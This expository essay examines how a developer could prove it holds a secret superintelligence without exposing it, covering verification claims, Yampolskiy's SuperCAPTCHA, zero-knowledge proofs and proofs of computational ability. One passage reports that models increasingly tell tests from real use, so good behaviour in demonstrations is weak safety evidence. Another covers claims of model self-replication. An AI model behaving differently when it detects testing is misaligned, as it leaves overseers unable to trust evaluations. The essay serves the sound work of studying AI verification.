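# Proving That a Secret Superintelligence Exists Without Revealing It

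## What would have to be proved, and what kept secret?

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including mathematics, engineering, military planning and the design of other AI systems. A developer that had built one might want others to know, perhaps so that a government would prepare or a rival would back down. The easiest way to convince people is to let them use the system or look inside it, but either makes it easier to steal or imitate. If the developer instead said nothing, a government or an international body would have to establish from the outside whether the system exists.

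The party that makes such a claim is the prover, and the party that checks it is the verifier. Nuclear inspectors and cryptographers have worked for decades on versions of this problem, in which one side must convince the other of a fact about an object that the other side may not examine. AI adds a difficulty because the object is a file, which a thief can copy without removing the original.

### Two meanings of one word

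The word "superintelligence" has needed some care since September 29, 2026, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requiring US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the order's policy paragraph, which commits the executive branch to the new terms "to the maximum extent permitted by law".

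The new terms cover the same technology as the old one. The order defines them as "the technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" (quoted in Bello, 2026, *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*). US law already defines that term very broadly, as any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). This definition includes email spam filters. It may still change, since Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

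The order defines "Super Intelligence" so broadly that any company with a spam filter could prove it owns one. Proof is hard in the older sense of the word, which refers to a level of ability. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and the scientific director of the non-profit LawZero, describes superintelligence as "smarter than humans across the board", and Bello, writing in October 2026, judged that existing systems had not yet reached that level. Some members of Congress also use this narrower sense. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a proposed ban on superintelligence as a line drawn against "one type of AI".

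A milder form of the problem exists already, because leading developers hold unreleased models, which they have trained and may use internally but have not offered to the public, that are stronger than the ones they sell. On October 6, 2026, Bello recounts, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that "an internal frontier model" had produced. Mathematicians could read the proofs, but they could not use the model. OpenAI released roughly half of the results unconfirmed, so checking had fallen behind even in mathematics, where a proof can be judged without knowing how it was produced. Bengio and several co-authors warned in September 2026 that companies will first make internal use of systems that automate AI research, and that outsiders might be unable to see this happening. If they are right, a first superintelligence would probably go unreleased for some time, during which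 its developer's claim might be the only evidence that it exists.

### Four claims

"We have a superintelligence" bundles several claims together, and good evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched:

- A given ability exists. Somebody, by some means, can do the thing.
- A machine produced the results, and people did not.
- One identified system has the ability, and the claimant controls that system.
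- No stronger system exists somewhere out of sight.

Suppose a company announces that it can find the prime factors of numbers too large for anyone else to factor. An outsider picks two very large primes, multiplies them, and sends the company only the product. If the company returns the two primes, it has proved its claim, because multiplying them confirms the answer, nobody could guess a prime of several hundred digits, and one success is enough to show that the ability exists.

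The outsider still does not know who or what found the factors. It may have been an AI system, or a dozen mathematicians with an unpublished algorithm and a warehouse of ordinary computers. Telling these apart takes evidence about how the work was done, such as answers that arrive faster than any hidden staff could write them. Even if a machine did the work, the company could have forwarded the question to another firm's model, or combined several specialized programs and described them as one mind. Control matters because a company that lacks it cannot promise to pause the system, restrict it or open it to inspection.

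Showing that no stronger system is hidden differs logically from showing that one exists, because the claim covers every computer on which such a system could run. Inspectors could find nothing in a thousand data centers and still miss a system in one they didn't visit. They must either search everywhere or account for all the resources that a hidden system would need. A government worried about a covert project, meaning an AI project whose existence is hidden by its owner, therefore has a far bigger job than a government watching a demonstration.

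Even the simplest claim about a superintelligence is harder to prove than the factoring example suggests, because "nearly all intellectual work" covers many abilities. A program that factors huge numbers may be useless at drafting a treaty, so demonstrating one ability doesn't prove the others. To make the general claim believable, a prover would need strong results across many fields, preferably ones the verifier chose, and the verifier would still be extrapolating from a sample.

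The two sides also have to agree on the claim before they test it. In 2024, as Bello recounts, researchers at Fudan University in China reported that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by replicating themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had. Definitions can also change within a single company. Anthropic's threshold for stronger precautions was a model that could "significantly help" certain groups create and deploy chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026, the company acknowledged that a new model met those words on a very literal reading, but maintained that the model did not pose the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. It rewrote the threshold in May. The change may have been justified, but a verifier can't rely much on a claim that the prover can reword after seeing the results.

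A test can show that a system has at least a certain level of ability, but it cannot easily show that the system has no more. Testers look only for abilities they think of, and they see only those they manage to draw out; OpenAI calls its own evaluations "a lower bound". Sometimes the tasks are also too easy to measure a system's full ability. METR, a non-profit, rates AI systems by the longest software tasks they complete at least half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 17 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. This is a minor problem for a developer that wants to prove strength, because "at least 16 hours" may be impressive enough, but a much bigger one for a verifier who needs to know that a system is weak.

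None of the four claims is about safety, so a developer could prove beyond doubt that it has a superintelligence and give everyone more reason to be alarmed. A demonstration shows what a system can do when its owner asks, but not what it would do with less supervision or whether the owner could stop it. Good behavior during a demonstration is also weak evidence of safety, because the system may detect that it is being tested. The International AI Safety Report, which Bello quotes, found it increasingly common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

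### Four secrets

"Without revealing it" can also mean several things. An owner may want to keep secret the system's weights, the methods that produced it, the details of what it can do, or the fact that it exists. The harm from disclosure would differ for each.

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A toy model of house prices might price a house at $50,000 plus $3,000 per square meter, so its weights are 50,000 and 3,000. Working them out took sales records and some calculation, but anyone who copies the two numbers can price houses just as well as whoever worked them out. Large AI models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and anyone who copies them likewise has the model, though running it still takes suitable machines. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fill one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

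Training methods consist of the model's design, the choice and preparation of data, and the many small tricks that make a large training run succeed. Someone who learns them must still train a model, which requires compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. People measure compute in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at best about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. At that speed, one chip would need more than 300 years to reach the EU's figure, and ten thousand would need about twelve days. (Analysts often state the capacity of a mixed collection of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it.) Stolen training methods therefore help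 mainly those who already have a great many chips. The methods are harder to guard than the weights in one respect, because a departing employee can remember the important ideas.

The details of what a system can do are sensitive even when nobody can copy it. If its developers reveal that it can break a particular widely used cipher, they warn everyone who relies on that cipher, which may be a public service, but they also tell every other codebreaker that it has a weakness. Much of the difficulty of research comes from not knowing whether a line of work leads anywhere, and a convincing demonstration removes that doubt for competitors.

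Any successful proof reveals to the verifier that the system exists, though the owner can limit the disclosure by proving it to one official instead of to the world. How much of the other three secrets the owner must also reveal depends on the claim. Proving that an ability exists may reveal only some detail about the ability. Proving that one particular system has it, and that the claimant controls that system, brings the verifier closer to the weights and the machines that hold them.

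### Willing and unwilling owners

A willing owner wants to be believed. It can answer questions, accept challenges, invite witnesses and sign statements, and it will usually pay the expenses. The verifier worries that the owner may exaggerate by secretly using hired experts, preparing answers in advance, or presenting another company's model as its own.

An unwilling owner wants nobody outside a small circle to know about the system. The owner ignores challenges or deliberately answers them badly. The verifier's worry is now concealment, so it must work from evidence the owner cannot easily suppress, such as chip purchases, electricity consumption and the movements of skilled staff. An owner can also be willing and unwilling at once. A state might gladly prove what the system in one building can do to draw attention away from another building.

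A company may have innocent reasons for keeping quiet about a model, such as unfinished testing or fear of theft. Outsiders are uninformed either way, and governments have begun to object. Signatories from 29 countries, along with the European Commission, have backed a Finnish and Norwegian call for an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Bello objects that states cannot act together on a threshold unless they have defined it together and know that it has been crossed.

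### Two tools from cryptography

Cryptography offers help mainly to the willing owner, and two of its ideas recur throughout the subject.

A hash commitment is a short published code that ties its owner to the exact text of a hidden document. The code comes from a hash function, which turns any file into a code of fixed length. The same file always gives the same code, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. Under the common function SHA-256, "hello" gives a code that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given SHA-256 code. A developer whose model has found a proof could therefore publish only the proof's code in March and release the proof itself in September. Anyone could then recompute the code and confirm that the proof existed, unchanged, in March. If the hidden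 text is short or easy to guess, the owner must add random characters before hashing it, or outsiders can hash their guesses until one matches. A commitment shows that a text existed by a certain date, but not that the text is true or that a machine wrote it. An owner could also commit to ten contradictory forecasts, then reveal the one that came true and keep the rest hidden.

A zero-knowledge proof is a procedure that convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A standard illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, and a color-blind verifier who suspects they are identical. The prover wants to show that the colors differ without saying which ball is which. The verifier shows her the balls, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or leaves them as they are. He then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the prover can see a difference,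 she is right every time. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the verifier is confident that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

The same idea works for statements about secret computations, such as the statement that a particular hidden set of weights produced a particular answer to a particular question. The statement has to be exact enough to settle mathematically. The claim that a system is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work is not exact enough until someone translates it into questions whose answers a verifier can check.

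## Can a system's answers alone prove that it exists?

The simplest approach for an owner willing to offer proof is to hide the system and show outsiders only its answers. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, worked out a protocol for this in *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs* (2012). He wanted the answers to show both that someone has the claimed ability and that it comes from a machine rather than hidden staff.

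### The inventor in the garage

Yampolskiy thought that a government agency or a large corporation would most likely build the first human-level AI, but he wrote for the case in which a lone inventor or a small team did. Their system would be worth trillions of dollars, and he expected security agencies, armies, multinational companies, foreign governments and rival scientists to come after it. They might steal the system, or detain the inventor to prevent leaks or to force an explanation of how it works. He also considered an inventor whom nobody believed, since AI has a history of exaggerated claims. That inventor could use the protocol to convince all the skeptics at once, without a separate demonstration for each.

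Yampolskiy assumes, "without going into details", that the inventor has already hidden the system by encrypting and obfuscating its code, staying anonymous and keeping its location secret. This assumes away much of the original problem. The protocol is meant to keep the proof from exposing the system's design, but it doesn't stop anyone from breaking in and stealing the system. It doesn't protect the inventor either, since claiming credit would reveal the inventor's identity to those enemies. The inventor could delay that danger by passing the test anonymously and publishing, along with the answers, a hash commitment to a statement of authorship, which could be opened when it seemed safe.

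### CAPTCHAs and AI-complete problems

A CAPTCHA is a test, such as reading a distorted word, that a website uses to keep out automated programs. In 2003, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues defined it in *CAPTCHA* as a program that can generate and grade tests that most humans can pass and current computer programs can't. They also formally defined the problems behind such tests, and Yampolskiy quotes that definition.

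"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" defines an AI problem as a triple (S, D, f). S is the set of possible questions, such as images of distorted words. D is the probability distribution from which the tester draws them, and f gives the correct answer to each, such as the word in the image. Some fraction of humanity must be able to answer correctly with probability above a chosen level δ. A program is a (δ, τ) solution if it answers correctly with probability at least δ and always finishes within time τ. The problem is (δ, τ)-hard if "no current program" is such a solution and "the AI community agrees it is hard to find such a solution".

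So a problem is hard in this sense partly because researchers agree that it is. As Yampolskiy put it, "If researchers say the problem is hard, it must be so." Von Ahn and colleagues defended their definition by pointing out that cryptography also relies on shared assumptions, such as the assumption that nobody can factor certain large numbers. They conceded that the AI assumption was shakier, because many AI researchers expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually.

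Yampolskiy wanted problems that only a machine with general intelligence could solve. Researchers had long called such problems "AI-complete" informally, and *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* gave the term a formal definition. He imagines a "Human Oracle", a function that can do anything that any human mind can do. A problem is AI-complete if the Human Oracle can solve it and if a reasonably fast procedure can translate every other problem the Oracle can solve into it. The definition is modeled on "NP-complete" problems in computer science, into which a large class of other problems can be translated in the same way. His starting example is the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that a judge takes it for a person. Any question that a human can answer could come up, so a machine that always passed could answer them all. Chess doesn't meet the definition, because a question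 about French history can't be encoded as a chess position.

### The SuperCAPTCHA

A "SuperCAPTCHA" is a CAPTCHA built on an AI-complete problem. By Yampolskiy's reasoning, only a human or a human-level machine could solve one, so the verifier has only to rule out humans. He does this by sheer quantity:

1. The verifier assembles an enormous number of SuperCAPTCHAs and sets a deadline that all of humanity, working together, could not meet.
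2. The prover's hidden system answers them all before the deadline.
3. Human graders pick answers at random and compare them with what a person would have produced.
4. Each good answer raises the public's confidence that a machine of human-level intelligence did the work.

Yampolskiy puts the world's population at 7 billion. If a test needs 50 billion hours of human effort and the answers arrive in one hour, all of humanity working for that hour could have done only about a seventh of the work. In his other example, the system must label and describe 100 billion random images in two minutes. That is about 14 images per person, so at two minutes per description, humanity would need roughly half an hour.

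Delivering the test would be hard. At 100 kilobytes per image, 100 billion images come to 10 petabytes, enough to fill 10,000 one-terabyte portable drives. The verifier could send the encrypted images weeks ahead and publish the key when the timed test begins.

Nobody could read 100 billion descriptions, so the graders check 300 chosen at random. If 1 percent of the descriptions are bad, each one chosen is good with probability 0.99, and all 300 are good with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. The graders therefore have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad description. This holds whether the whole set contains a million descriptions or 100 billion, so 300 checks are enough for a test of any size.

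Rarer faults are harder to catch. If one description in a thousand is bad, which would still mean 100 million bad ones, 300 checks find an example only about 26 percent of the time. Careless grading also makes faults harder to catch. If 1 percent of the descriptions are bad and graders overlook half of the bad ones they read, 300 checks would catch one 78 percent of the time, and it would take 600 checks to get back to 95 percent. The graders must also choose which descriptions to check only after the prover has fixed all of its answers. Otherwise the prover could assign its best people to the 300 that will be checked.

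Yampolskiy adds that even failed attempts would be somewhat useful, because cheaters would produce a large collection of labeled images. He also suggests that the inventor could have the system design new SuperCAPTCHAs. A verifier should refuse to use these, since a prover that designs its own test can choose questions it has already answered.

### Speed and hardware

The volume of a system's answers rules out people as the source, but not an ordinary AI model running on a large number of chips. The amount of hardware needed is easy to estimate.

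Language models read and write text in word fragments called tokens. A model that uses 10 billion parameters (also called weights) for each token performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter, or 2 × 10¹⁰ per token. If it processes 1,000 tokens for each image, 100 billion images require 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Finishing in 120 seconds requires 1.7 × 10²² operations per second. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed of 10¹⁵, which is generous for a model that is writing text, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the task would require about 42 million H100s.

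With fewer chips the same model would produce the same descriptions, only later:

| Number of H100s | Time to describe 100 billion images |
|---|---|
| 8 (one server) | about 20 years |
| 10,000 | about 6 days |
| 1.7 million | about 50 minutes |
| 42 million | 2 minutes |

The third row is roughly the computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). All four rows describe the same model, with the same intelligence, but it passes the test in only one.

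The estimate is rough, and the precision of the arithmetic alone can halve it. The figure of 10¹⁵ applies to 16-bit numbers. Many companies run their models on 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast, at a listed 1,979 trillion operations a second (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*). The test would then need about 21 million chips. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that capacity equal to 12 million H100s made up roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute in July 2026, which implies a world total equal to about 44 million H100s. Passing the two-minute test would therefore have taken between about half and nearly all of the world's AI computing power.

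An inventor running a true superintelligence on one server in a garage would fail this test, however brilliant its answers, because the server could not produce enough of them. An owner with enough hardware to pass could hardly keep its location secret. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power demand of 15 million such chips at over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. At the same rate, 21 million chips would draw around 14 gigawatts.

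The computing power required is also becoming less of a barrier. Emberson calculated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that pace held for two more years, even the 42 million chips would be less than a tenth of the total. The test's 100 trillion tokens of text are already a commonplace quantity. In *There Will Never Be Enough Compute*, mithils3 cites a 2026 announcement by Google that its products process 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 100 trillion a day. Li and Bye (2026) estimated in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the best current models. A company could soon show the output of a large country's workforce without having a system more intelligent than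 its competitors' systems.

A longer deadline would solve part of this problem. Ten thousand H100s could finish the images in about six days. At two minutes per description, matching that pace would take about 24 million people working around the clock, and no company is secretly employing that many. Yampolskiy's two-minute limit guards against all of humanity working together to fake the result. A verifier who doesn't suspect that could allow several thousand times as long. More provers could meet the longer deadline, but meeting it would not distinguish a superintelligence from a competent model.

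### Human-level answers

Yampolskiy's conclusion depends on the premise that only a human or a human-level machine could have written the descriptions, which his own classification supports only weakly. He requires a problem that has been proved AI-complete, and in the companion paper he offers such proofs for the Turing test, question answering and speech understanding. His sample tasks for the SuperCAPTCHA are different: describing a random image in detail, writing a book as good as a human author's, and writing a program that simulates human-level intelligence. He lists image understanding only among the "strong candidates" that nobody had yet shown to be AI-complete. He classes programming as "AI-hard", meaning at least as difficult as the AI-complete problems but not one of them, because some programming assignments may be beyond any human.

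Even a proof that a system had passed a test of image understanding wouldn't show that it had general intelligence. Image understanding is arguably AI-complete because a picture can contain anything, including a page of unsolved mathematics, so a machine that could explain every possible picture would need general intelligence. But a test would use a random sample of pictures, and most of those would show streets, dogs and dinners. A model that described those well but failed on every page of mathematics would probably pass, because the graders would seldom draw such a page.

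Quite limited programs have solved CAPTCHAs. Future Timeline (2024) described research in which a fine-tuned version of the object detector YOLOv8 solved every CAPTCHA it met that asked users to click on pictures of buses, stairs or crosswalks. Earlier attempts had succeeded 68 to 71 percent of the time. YOLOv8 finds objects in images and can't hold a conversation. General models have since caught up with the SuperCAPTCHA's harder tasks as well. Public models can describe photographs in detail and draft a whole book, though whether the book matches a human author's depends a good deal on which author it is compared with.

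What a SuperCAPTCHA can prove depends on when the prover takes it. Passing the image test in 2012 would have been astonishing, because no public program of the time could describe arbitrary photographs well. A pass in 2026 would mostly be evidence that the prover had used a lot of computing power. A verifier would therefore need to choose tasks that the best public models still fail.

The new tasks would also have to be harder than the definition of AI-complete allows. The Human Oracle must be able to solve every AI-complete problem, so a test built from them contains no question beyond human ability. The graders also look for the description a person would have written, so if the system noticed a sign of disease in an X-ray that no radiologist can see, a grader might mark the answer wrong.

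Yampolskiy's argument that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence relies partly on an "intelligence explosion", in which a human-level machine designs a smarter one, which designs a smarter one still. This is a forecast, and the test provides no evidence for it. He also assumes that faster hardware can make any AI program exceed human speed by any desired factor. Such speed would give its owner real power, and a government might reasonably want to know about it. But a superintelligence would have to produce better work as well as more of it, and ten million fair translators working in parallel would only produce more fair translations.

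### What the answers give away

Yampolskiy presents the SuperCAPTCHA as a kind of zero-knowledge proof, and the two are checked in similar ways. In the version of zero-knowledge proofs he describes, the prover splits a proof into pieces and hides each one, and the verifier picks a piece at random to open. Each piece found to be sound makes it more likely that the whole proof is sound. The SuperCAPTCHA's graders similarly check a sample of descriptions. But unlike a true zero-knowledge proof, the SuperCAPTCHA doesn't guarantee that it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim.

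Each description is a sample of the system's output, so anyone with 100 billion of them could use them to study the system's strengths and blind spots or to train an imitation. Yampolskiy's later paper, *Unownability of AI*, says that any useful model "leaks information, which makes it impossible to prevent model stealing".

Hash commitments would reduce the leak considerably. The prover could add random characters to each description, hash it separately and publish only the hashes, which at 32 bytes each would fill about three terabytes. The graders would then choose 300 images, and the prover would release only the descriptions of those images. The sampling calculation would stay the same, but outsiders would see 300 descriptions instead of 100 billion. They would still learn something from those 300, so the proof would not be zero-knowledge.

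### Later versions

Yampolskiy reused the idea in "How to Prove You Invented Superintelligence So No One Else Can Steal It", a chapter of the 2016 book *Artificial Superintelligence*. The chapter's title echoes that of a 1986 paper on zero-knowledge proofs by Manuel Blum, who later helped invent CAPTCHAs. The chapter keeps the section headings of the 2012 paper, from "Zero Knowledge Proof" to "Supercaptcha".

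In *Artificial Superintelligence*, a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2015) called the chapter "a cute game" for somebody who cared more about passing a computer science class than about making money or keeping the superintelligence from destroying the world. This criticism is partly fair in the case of the inventor in the garage, who could earn a fortune by using the system quietly. Yampolskiy grants that covert use would be safer than his protocol for anyone willing to give up the credit. The criticism applies less to a company that needs to convince a government, because its whole aim in using the protocol is to be believed.

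The paper's idea of examining the system's output rather than the system itself is worth keeping. The verifier then needs no access to the weights, the code or the building, and doesn't have to understand how the system works. A few hundred random checks are enough to judge a body of work too large for anyone to read. These advantages remain if the verifier replaces image descriptions with problems that no public model or human expert can solve, and sets a deadline too short for any plausible human staff to meet.

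Better questions would still not tie the answers to a particular system. In *Unownability of AI*, Yampolskiy acknowledged that his method shows only access to a system with the required ability and "does not bind an agent claiming ownership to a particular implementation".

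## Can an ability be proved without revealing the method?

In 1535 two teachers of arithmetic in Venice, Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia, set each other thirty problems in a contest. They left the problems under seal with a notary, and whoever solved more of them within forty or fifty days would win. All of Fior's problems required solving equations of the form x³ + px = q. Luca Pacioli had written in a well-known treatise that no general rule could solve these, but Fior had learned one from his teacher, Scipione dal Ferro, who never published it. *How Tartaglia Solved the Cubic Equation* (Katscher, 2011) dates Tartaglia's own discovery of the rule to February 12, eight days before the deadline. Tartaglia then solved all thirty of Fior's problems in two hours, while Fior solved none of Tartaglia's.

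Anyone could check Tartaglia's answers without knowing his rule. MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan* gives a translation of one of Fior's problems, about a tree 12 braccia (arm's lengths) high that breaks in two. The height of the standing part is the cube root of the length of the fallen part. If x is the height of the standing part, then x + x³ = 12. A modern contestant could announce that x is 2.144, and anyone could check this by adding 2.144 to its cube, about 9.855, to get 11.999.

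The decimal reveals almost nothing about how the contestant found it. The exact answer reveals a great deal:

x = ∛(√(973/27) + 6) − ∛(√(973/27) − 6)

The 6 is half of 12, and 973/27 is 6² plus 1/27, so a good mathematician could work back from this answer to the rule. In 1539 Girolamo Cardano, a physician and mathematician in Milan, asked Tartaglia for the contest problems with their solutions. Tartaglia refused, because Cardano would "at once understand the rule" from a single solved case. He revealed the rule later that year, after Cardano swore never to publish it. MacTutor's *Niccolò Tartaglia* recounts that Cardano then learned of dal Ferro's earlier discovery, decided that the oath didn't cover it, and printed the rule in 1545.

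Fior gave away part of his secret before the contest began just by claiming to have one, and no cryptography can prevent that kind of leak. He had said that a great mathematician showed him the rule thirty years earlier. According to History News Network's *A Mathematical Duel in 16th Century Venice (Excerpt)*, Tartaglia took this seriously enough to put off his other work and look for the rule. Cardano had also believed Pacioli until he heard about the contest, and he then searched for the rule himself without success.

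### What zero knowledge requires

Cryptographers have worked out how to stop the other leaks. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, treat a proof as a conversation. The prover may have unlimited computing power. The verifier has an ordinary computer and can flip coins in private. A zero-knowledge proof must meet three conditions:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the verifier almost always accepts it.
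- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it, except with a tiny probability.
- Zero knowledge: a program that never talks to the prover, and knows only that the statement is true, could have produced a record of the conversation that nobody could in practice tell from a real one.

The program in the last condition is a simulator. In the game with the red and green balls, the color-blind verifier knows whether he swapped them, so he can write out his question and the correct answer without the prover's help. He learns nothing from a record he could have written alone. The game still convinces him, because the prover had to answer without seeing whether he swapped the balls. The definition requires a simulator for every possible verifier, including one who breaks the rules to extract information.

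Manuel Blum applied the idea to mathematical theorems in a 1986 lecture. Blum (1987), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, begins with a prover who claims to know a Hamilton cycle, a round trip through a network that visits every node exactly once. Such a route can be very hard to find in a large network, but anyone can check one. The prover and verifier repeat the following steps:

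1. The prover secretly shuffles the nodes and locks the name of each in a box. For every pair of nodes, the prover locks another box containing 1 if a link joins them and 0 if not. A network of five nodes needs 15 boxes.
2. The verifier flips a coin. On heads, the prover opens every box, and the verifier checks that they describe the right network. On tails, the prover opens only the boxes for the links along the route, and the verifier checks that each contains a 1.

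A prover who doesn't know a route can lock up either the real network or a fake one with an easy route. Each choice fails on one side of the coin, so the chance of passing k rounds is at most 1 in 2ᵏ. The verifier sees only a shuffled copy of a network he already has or a ring of randomly placed links, and he could have drawn either one himself. Blum's simulator does this by guessing the coin flip, filling the boxes to suit, and restarting the round if the guess was wrong. Each round takes two attempts on average.

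Blum then extended the method to any theorem provable in a standard logical system, if the prover states an upper limit on the proof's length. A developer whose model had proved a famous conjecture could therefore convince mathematicians that it had a proof without showing them any of it. They would learn that the conjecture was true and roughly how long a proof might be. The developer would first have to translate the proof into a fully formal language, and a long proof could require a lot of computation.

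The last words of Blum's title refer to a useful side effect. The verifier can't use a record of the conversation to convince a third party, because anyone can fake one. A company could therefore convince one government, and if an official leaked the transcript, outsiders would have no reason to believe it. This is a drawback if the government needs to persuade its allies.

A developer that wants to convince everybody needs a proof that it can publish. Scientific American's *How ‘effectively zero-knowledge’ proofs could transform cryptography* describes a new kind of proof, which the computer scientist Rahul Ilango presented in 2025. His proofs need no back-and-forth between prover and verifier, and they can't establish anything false. In exchange, they meet a slightly weaker standard of secrecy, which requires only that the usual axioms of mathematics can't disprove the existence of a simulator.

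### Knowing an answer and being able to find one

Blum's protocol shows that the prover knows a proof, but not that the prover could find another. A claim about factoring can likewise concern the number itself ("This number has exactly two prime factors"), what the speaker knows ("I know its factors"), or what the speaker can do ("I can factor any 500-digit number"). Tompa, in *Zero Knowledge Interactive Proofs of Knowledge*, imagines an associate who hands over a 500-digit number and claims to know its factors. The claim could be true even if the associate has no talent for factoring, because they could have picked two primes and multiplied them. A developer that announces a superintelligence is claiming an ability, as is someone who says they can factor any 500-digit number.

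Cryptographers say that a machine knows a secret if an imaginary program called an extractor could recover the secret from it. The extractor questions the prover as a verifier would, but it can also return the prover to an earlier state and ask a different question. If an extractor could recover the secret from any prover that passes the test, then passing requires the secret. In Blum's game, the extractor would have the prover open the same set of boxes both ways, which would reveal the route. A real verifier can't rewind the prover, so he sees each set opened only one way.

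Moti Yung, then at IBM, extended this definition from secrets to abilities in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Computational Power* (1990). He imagined that the US National Security Agency had announced an efficient method of factoring. Cryptologists would demand to see the method, and the agency would refuse because it was secret. Yung's solution is a test with several rounds. In each round, the verifier creates a random number whose factors it knows, and the agency proves that it knows them too.

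The agency gives a zero-knowledge proof instead of an answer because answers can leak the secret, as Tartaglia's cube roots did. Yung illustrates the problem with square roots. As a small example, suppose the secret is the factors of 15. The verifier squares 2 and asks for a number whose square leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15. The numbers 2, 7, 8 and 13 all qualify, and the prover doesn't know which one the verifier started with. Two of these four answers reveal the factors. If the prover answers 7, the verifier subtracts 2 and gets 5, a factor of 15. If it answers 8, the difference is 6, which shares the factor 3 with 15.

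Yung assumes that a prover without the secret method could factor at most half of the numbers the verifier sends. Such a prover would factor twenty in a row by luck about once in a million tests. A verifier might prefer to allow for occasional mistakes, since even a highly capable AI system could make them, but this takes a larger sample. By Yung's formula, the chance that a prover without the method factors at least three quarters of k numbers is at most e^(−k/16), so reaching one in a million takes about 220 numbers.

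Yung's test, like Yampolskiy's SuperCAPTCHA, shows only that the prover has access to a system with the ability. The prover doesn't have to understand the method or even own the machine.

Bellare and Goldreich (1992) generalized the definition in *Proving Computational Ability*. They fix a problem and a probability distribution from which the verifier draws examples of it. A test proves ability if an extractor could solve such examples by using any prover that passes. If a prover passes with probability p and the test tolerates an error of κ, the extractor must succeed within an average of n^c/(p − κ) steps, where n is the length of the input and c is a constant. The extractor can therefore solve the problem efficiently with a prover that always passes, but it may take very long with one that passes with probability barely above κ. The test doesn't establish any ability if the prover's probability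 of passing is κ or lower.

They also distinguish between "solving" a problem and "strongly solving" it. A machine solves a problem if it can search random examples until it finds one it can answer, and strongly solves it if it can answer the example it is given. The same distinction applies to research. A company that publishes the conjectures its model has proved, but says nothing about those on which it failed, has shown the weaker ability. To show the stronger one, it would have to let someone else choose the conjectures.

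### A verifier who wants free answers

In *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson describe a test that a reader can carry out on paper. The test uses graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the nodes of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles are not isomorphic, even though both have six nodes and six links, with two links at every node.

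The prover claims that two graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly picks one of them, renames its nodes at random and sends the result. The prover must say which graph it came from. If the graphs are the same, the scrambled copy contains no clue, and even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. A prover that can't tell two different graphs apart also has to guess. As with the colored balls, the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. The verifier can see for himself that the hexagon and the triangles differ, but he could run the same test on graphs with thousands of nodes that he doesn't know how to compare.

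This works well if the verifier is honest. Suppose instead that he has a third graph, which he knows is a disguised copy of one of the two, but he hasn't been able to work out which. He sends it as though he had scrambled it himself, and the prover's answer tells him which one it is. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar example with numbers, in which a cheating verifier sends the number 42 and learns a fact about it that he had no known way to compute quickly.

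Tartaglia suspected Cardano of the same trick. In January 1539 a bookseller brought him eight questions from Cardano, and Tartaglia replied that Cardano couldn't solve them and had sent them "to be worked out by me". In his next letter Cardano enclosed two new questions and had the messenger carry the solutions separately, so that Tartaglia would not think he had sent the questions "rather to get than to give". The etiquette of mathematical duels already forbade a contestant to pose a question he couldn't solve himself, according to History News Network.

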